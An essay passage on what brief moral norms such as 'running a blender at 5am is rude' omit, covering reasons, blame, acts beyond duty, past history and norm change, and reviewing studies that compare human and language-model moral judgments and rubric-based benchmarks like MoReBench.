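A short norm such as "Cutting in line is wrong" joins a judgment to an action. It doesn't record why the action is wrong or how much the person is to blame, though people who judge a neighbour's conduct usually have a view on both. It also doesn't indicate who owes an apology, even to a reader who knows all its exceptions. Existing formats can record some of this missing information.

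### Reasons

Suppose two people break the norm "It is wrong to eat a colleague's food from the office fridge". One eats the lunch of a nurse who has no time to buy another. The other eats a yoghurt that its owner had forgotten and would have thrown away. People who agree about the lunch can disagree about the yoghurt, depending on whether they think the norm is about harm or about asking permission.

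In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden difference between people and language models. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, that seemed to depend on moral considerations and not just on facts or wording. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item, as did seven models. For three of the five parts, people and models also chose the grounds for their labels from fixed lists. One list had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

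Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The reasons behind the verdicts matched much less. When people could tick several principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides ticked by the number at least one side ticked. If a person ticks harm and respect, and a model ticks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third.

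| Overlap in principles | Two annotators | Two leading models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The annotators also differed widely from one another (first column), so the low overlap with the models (last column) mostly reflects how varied people's reasons are.

The grounds that annotators and models chose are better evidence of a difference between them. In one item, a driver claims to be exempt from a toll because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Stealing a car is wrong, but it doesn't affect whether the driver owes the toll. Across all the excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), whereas models chose "morally wrong" more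 than 55% of the time. Several models even chose "morally wrong" for someone who won't walk the dog today because they walked it yesterday, though this excuse is weak rather than immoral.

The researchers picked the items by hand and used only one style of prompt, and the five annotators had a broadly Central European background. They also required a single status for each excuse, though the toll-booth excuse is arguably both irrelevant and wrong. A model's stated ground may not be what produced its verdict.

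The defeasible rules of thumb already attach reasons to contexts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, go further and link each reason to the facts behind it and the action it supports. Their annotators watched short first-person videos and recorded only what they could see. In this format, the blender case might become:

```
light next door is off     → someone is probably asleep → wait until eight
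child can't swallow solids → child needs liquid food    → run the blender now
```

Two people separately annotated 20 clips. Their agreement was 0.91 on reasons but only 0.61 on which action to take, so people can evidently share the reasons and still disagree about what to do. The ETHICS study showed the opposite pattern.

Annotating one clip in this format takes 30 to 45 minutes, so annotating as many clips as Social Chemistry 101 has rules would take at least 146,000 hours. The score also depends little on the reasons given. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasons but kept the correct facts and actions, the result still scored 0.83 out of 1, because reasons affect only one of the score's three components.

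### Blame

Two people each run a blender at 5am and wake a neighbour. One knows the time, but the other thinks it is eight because her clock reset during a power cut. The blender norm covers both cases, and the lost sleep is the same, but few people would blame them equally.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish stating a norm, evaluating an event in light of it, and evaluating the person involved. They apply wrongness to behaviour and blame to a person. They point out that someone can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but can't acceptably say that a man deserves blame without giving grounds.

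In their theory, people reach a judgment of blame in steps:

1. They notice an event that violates a norm.
2. They decide whether a person caused it.
3. They decide whether that person acted intentionally.
4. If so, they consider the person's reasons. A good reason lowers blame, and a selfish or vengeful one raises it.
5. If not, they consider whether the person should have prevented the event, and whether the person could have foreseen and prevented it.

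The neighbour with the wrong clock woke someone unintentionally. She had a duty to avoid waking people, so her blame depends on whether she could have known the time. If the clock was flashing, she could have known it was wrong, and she deserves some blame. The other neighbour ran the blender intentionally but may not have wanted to wake anyone, so how people arrive at blame also depends on whether they are judging the running of the blender or the waking.

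The theory clearly distinguishes justifications from excuses. A driver who hits the next car might say that it was in a blind spot. This is an excuse, because it implies that the driver couldn't have prevented the collision. A driver who says they swerved to avoid a child is giving a justification, because they admit to choosing the manoeuvre and defend the choice. Similarly, feeding a sick child justifies using the blender at 5am, while a faulty clock only excuses it. The defeasible rules of thumb would probably treat both as contexts that make the action "more acceptable". That is misleading for the clock, which makes the neighbour less blameworthy but doesn't make using a blender at 5am any more acceptable.

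When Malle and colleagues published their theory of blame, other researchers had tested parts of it, but only their own laboratory had tested the whole. Niemi and Young (2014) replied in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* that some cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Malle and colleagues do cite a study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently thought the rape more preventable and blamed her more. The theory can describe how people reach that judgment, but the judgment is still unjust. A collection of blame ratings would include such prejudices too.

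None of the formats described so far has fields for these steps. Moral Stories records an intention, but gives the moral and the immoral action the same one. A NormBank annotator could type the constraint "thinks it is eight", but the label would still apply to the behavior. A format for blame might look like this:

```
event:                  neighbour woken at 5am
caused by:              Dana
intentional:            no
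duty to prevent it:     yes
could have prevented:   yes, the clock was flashing
blame:                  some
```

These fields describe one event, so they can't simply go into a general norm. Someone would also have to fill them in from evidence. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the same theory, communities set further norms for how much evidence blame requires.

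### Acts beyond duty

A short norm can leave out whether a permissible choice is also generous. For example, "It's OK to buy whichever blender you like" covers both a shopper who pays extra for the quietest model to spare the neighbours, which is generous, and one who simply picks red over blue.

McNamara's *Doing Well Enough* (1996) gives a more dramatic example. A fire has trapped an infant, and the firefighters have rightly concluded that the building is too dangerous for anyone to have a duty to go in. A passing mailwoman runs in anyway, suffers severe burns and drops the infant from a window to safety. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning they go beyond what duty requires.

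The three deontic statuses are obligatory, optional and forbidden. A heroic rescue is optional, and so is wearing black socks. Both classifications are correct, but they don't distinguish a heroic act from an indifferent one. McNamara argues that ethicists and logicians have often made matters worse by treating "optional" as if it meant "indifferent". If every act were obligatory, forbidden or indifferent, nobody could go beyond duty, because acts that do so, such as the rescue, are optional but not indifferent.

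One might try to define a heroic act as one that is optional but not indifferent. McNamara shows why this fails:

1. If rescuing the infant is optional, so is not rescuing it.
2. If it matters morally whether she rescues the infant, it matters whether she doesn't, since these are the same question.
3. So staying outside is also optional but not indifferent.
4. By the proposed definition, staying outside is heroic too.

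His solution adds the idea of the minimum, which is what people do when they meet all their obligations in the least good way that is still acceptable. An act goes beyond duty if it is permissible and doing the minimum rules it out:

```
beyond duty(p) = permissible(p) and minimum(not p)
```

The mailwoman's rescue goes beyond duty and staying outside does not, because doing the minimum means staying outside. Wearing black socks doesn't go beyond duty either, because she could do the minimum in socks of any colour. The definition concerns only what people do, so she would still have gone beyond duty if she had only wanted to be on the news, though people might admire her less.

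Existing labels could record most of this distinction. Together, the judgment label in Social Chemistry 101 and the severity label in the Moral Integrity Corpus separate cases that neither can separate alone:

| Action | Doing it | Not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing the infant | Very good | Fine |
| Feeding your own child | Good | Very bad |
| Wearing black socks | OK | Fine |

### Better, worse and good enough

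People can also meet the same obligation well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* describes someone who must contact another person and can email, call or visit. The norm "You should contact them" covers all three options without ranking them. If a more personal approach is morally better, emailing is the minimum, calling is better than the minimum, and visiting is best. An apology for the blender could vary in the same way, from a text message to a visit with breakfast.

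Not everyone thinks that acts beyond duty form a separate class. *Must We Be Perfect?* argues that goodness comes in degrees, and that this fits better with rejecting the class. Even on that view, the bare norm that people should apologize leaves out how good each apology is.

Wrongs also come in degrees. Ten minutes of blending at 5am is worse than ten seconds, but McNamara's scheme classes all wrongs as forbidden, and a worker using the five-step scale might mark both as "bad". Comparing two actions directly, as Scruples does, captures the difference better. But comparisons don't show which action is the minimum required. People could all rank visiting above calling and calling above emailing, yet disagree about whether an email is enough.

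### What happened before

One neighbour runs a blender at 5am for the first time, and another does so a week after promising the person next door never to do it again. The two acts look identical that morning, but the second also breaks a promise and gives the person next door a reason to distrust the neighbour's next promise.

In the ETHICS study, annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle when they judged excuses, in 27% of their choices. The models cited it much less. Machidon and colleagues point out that a promise depends on an earlier commitment and on the trust that someone placed in it. In another item, a seller expects a customer to recommend him because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators thought he deserved this, but the three leading models and both Gemma models labelled the expectation unreasonable. The researchers suggest that people saw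 a recommendation as a fair return for a good deal, while the models required a more formal claim. This is only one item, though, and its odd wording, that he deserves to be "well advertised", could confuse anyone.

A rule of thumb can include one past event, as in "It is wrong to run a blender at 5am after promising not to," but not years of favours, complaints and half-kept promises. The calculus that manages Karli's medical records stores the order of her instructions, but not whether anyone followed them. A field for earlier events would be easy to add to most formats but hard to fill, because the sources often leave out the history. Forum users, for example, usually give it in the body of a post, and Social Chemistry 101 kept only the titles.

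### How norms last and change

In one building, anyone who runs a blender at 5am gets an angry note under the door. In a similar building nearby, people stopped complaining years ago, and half the residents now run blenders before work. "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" may be true of the first building but no longer true of the second.

Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a pattern that a group maintains through its reactions, and they propose three tests for identifying one. The first is whether members' behaviour becomes more alike. The second is whether the pattern disappears when members can no longer reward or punish each other, though a pattern that outlasts its enforcement can still count. The third is whether similar groups can settle on different patterns. They cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Almost everyone in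 a village divided it on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Quiet hours may well vary between similar blocks of flats in the same way.

These tests require watching a group or changing how its members can react, so they can't be run on a sentence. Researchers could date each entry in a collection and ask again every few years, which would show changes in opinion but not their causes.

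An AI system that joined a group could instead try to learn its norms from how members react. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models discussing exam questions. Two established models followed a hidden norm, and a newcomer, the small Gemma 3 4B, had to work it out. The 48 norms, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", were arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't know them from training. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied only "No response" and withheld reasoning that would have helped it answer the question.

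A newcomer that could look back at its last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers then added a separate step in which a model edited the newcomer's message to fit the group. In some versions the model first inferred a rule, and in one it compared accepted messages with rejected ones. The editing step helped a good deal, but success varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

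In the next experiment, the established models also had personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, a group might require a smiley face while one member happens to write in lowercase. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. Paying attention to rejected messages reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established models long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most newcomers kept copying, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the editing step, both fell by more than half. Children in other studies, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

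Wynn and colleagues conclude that models imitate behaviour without learning which parts a group enforces. The experiments support this for the setups they tested, but the task was unusually hard. "No response" does not indicate what went wrong, and no people attempted the task for comparison. If the last experiment included length norms such as writing more than 400 words, the 200-word limit made those impossible to follow. All the norms concerned the form of a message. Models have already learned in training that people dislike noise at 5am, so the results matter most for local customs and norms that have changed since then.

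### Do rubrics restore what is missing?

Another response is to replace the single norm with a long list. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a climbing team should turn back when a member shows signs of altitude sickness. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric, a list of at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about it, and another expert reviewed the list. In all, 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. Each criterion should cover a single point, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A short rubric for the sick child's breakfast might be:

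```
+3   notes that the neighbour is probably asleep
+3   notes that the child needs liquid food
+2   explains how these two considerations weigh against each other
+1   suggests apologizing to the neighbour
−3   advises letting the child go hungry until eight
```

A language model checks an answer against each criterion. By the paper's description, a perfect answer scores 100 and one that gets everything wrong scores 0, which amounts to:

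```
score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided)
            / sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs
```

The rubric restores much of what a short norm leaves out. It includes the reasons on both sides and the facts of the case, and a response can earn credit for suggesting that the parent apologize. It also doesn't require a particular verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55.

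The rubric is weaker on how the considerations fit together. In the blender example, an answer that meets every criterion except the third scores 10 out of 12, or 83%, without weighing the child's needs against the neighbour's. The weights don't fill this gap, because they measure how important it is for an answer to make a point, and a point that is essential to mention can still be outweighed. About a quarter of MoReBench's criteria do assess how an answer integrates its considerations. Across the 14 models in the results table, reasoning satisfied 48% of these criteria on average, compared with 53% of those about identifying considerations and 81% of those about avoiding harmful advice. A model can satisfy a negative criterion by leaving something out, which may partly explain the 81% figure.

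Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these rubrics score language models too low. They had three leading models write their own rubrics for 100 of the cases. The models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. They also found that 44% of 11,450 criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

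Some of this rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The new scores also hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Zhu and Lazar take such results as evidence that even small models can weigh considerations well. It seems more likely that the rewritten criteria mostly test whether an answer mentions the right things. The paper itself warns that listing considerations is not the same as reasoning, and that rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations weighed before it.

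Rubric writers face the same problem as the annotators who wrote about tipping cashiers. A criterion specific enough to suit the case may reflect one writer's line of argument, but a general one suits almost any answer. Most criteria are themselves short norms about what a good answer should mention. They restore much of what the blender sentence omits, but only for one case. The rubric for the sick child's breakfast has no criterion about clocks, so it doesn't help in judging the neighbour who thought it was eight.
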